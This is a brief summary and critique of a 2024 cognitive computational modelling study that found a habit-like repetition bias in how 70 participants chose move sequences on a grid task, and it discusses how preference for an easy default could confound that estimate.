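Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Computational Model Reveals Repetition Bias in a Sequential Decision-Making Task*, looked for a repetition effect in 70 people. On each of 320 trials, participants had six seconds to make four moves on a grid and collect a point total as close as possible to a target. The screen highlighted a default sequence of moves and its expected points, but this sequence gave the best expected reward on only 43.75% of trials. Both halves of the experiment used the same differences between the target and the default's points,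 so someone guided only by expected reward should have used the default equally often in each half.

Use of the default rose from 53.3% to 55.2%, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and it did not rise significantly on trials where another sequence was better. Participants did become more likely to begin with the default's first move, and the number of different sequences they used fell from 16.9 in the first half to 15.3 in the second. However, those who narrowed their choices most also tended to improve their rewards most, so learning which sequences gave higher rewards could explain some of the narrowing.

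Legler and colleagues then compared computational models of the choices. Their account combines planning for reward with a bias based on how often a person has chosen each sequence, regardless of its outcome. Models with both influences explained the data best, and the strength of the bias varied considerably between people. The simple counts may have missed this bias because habit can make people keep using the default when another sequence is better, but can also make them slow to return to the default when it becomes the best choice again.

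The model-based result depends on modelling the other influences correctly. The default was easy to use under time pressure, and a bonus sometimes made it more attractive. People with a constant preference for the easy option would choose it often from the start. If the model had no separate term for this preference, the preference could inflate the estimated effect of past choices. An experimenter could reduce this ambiguity by randomly assigning people to practise different sequences that are equally easy and equally well rewarded, then letting them choose freely.
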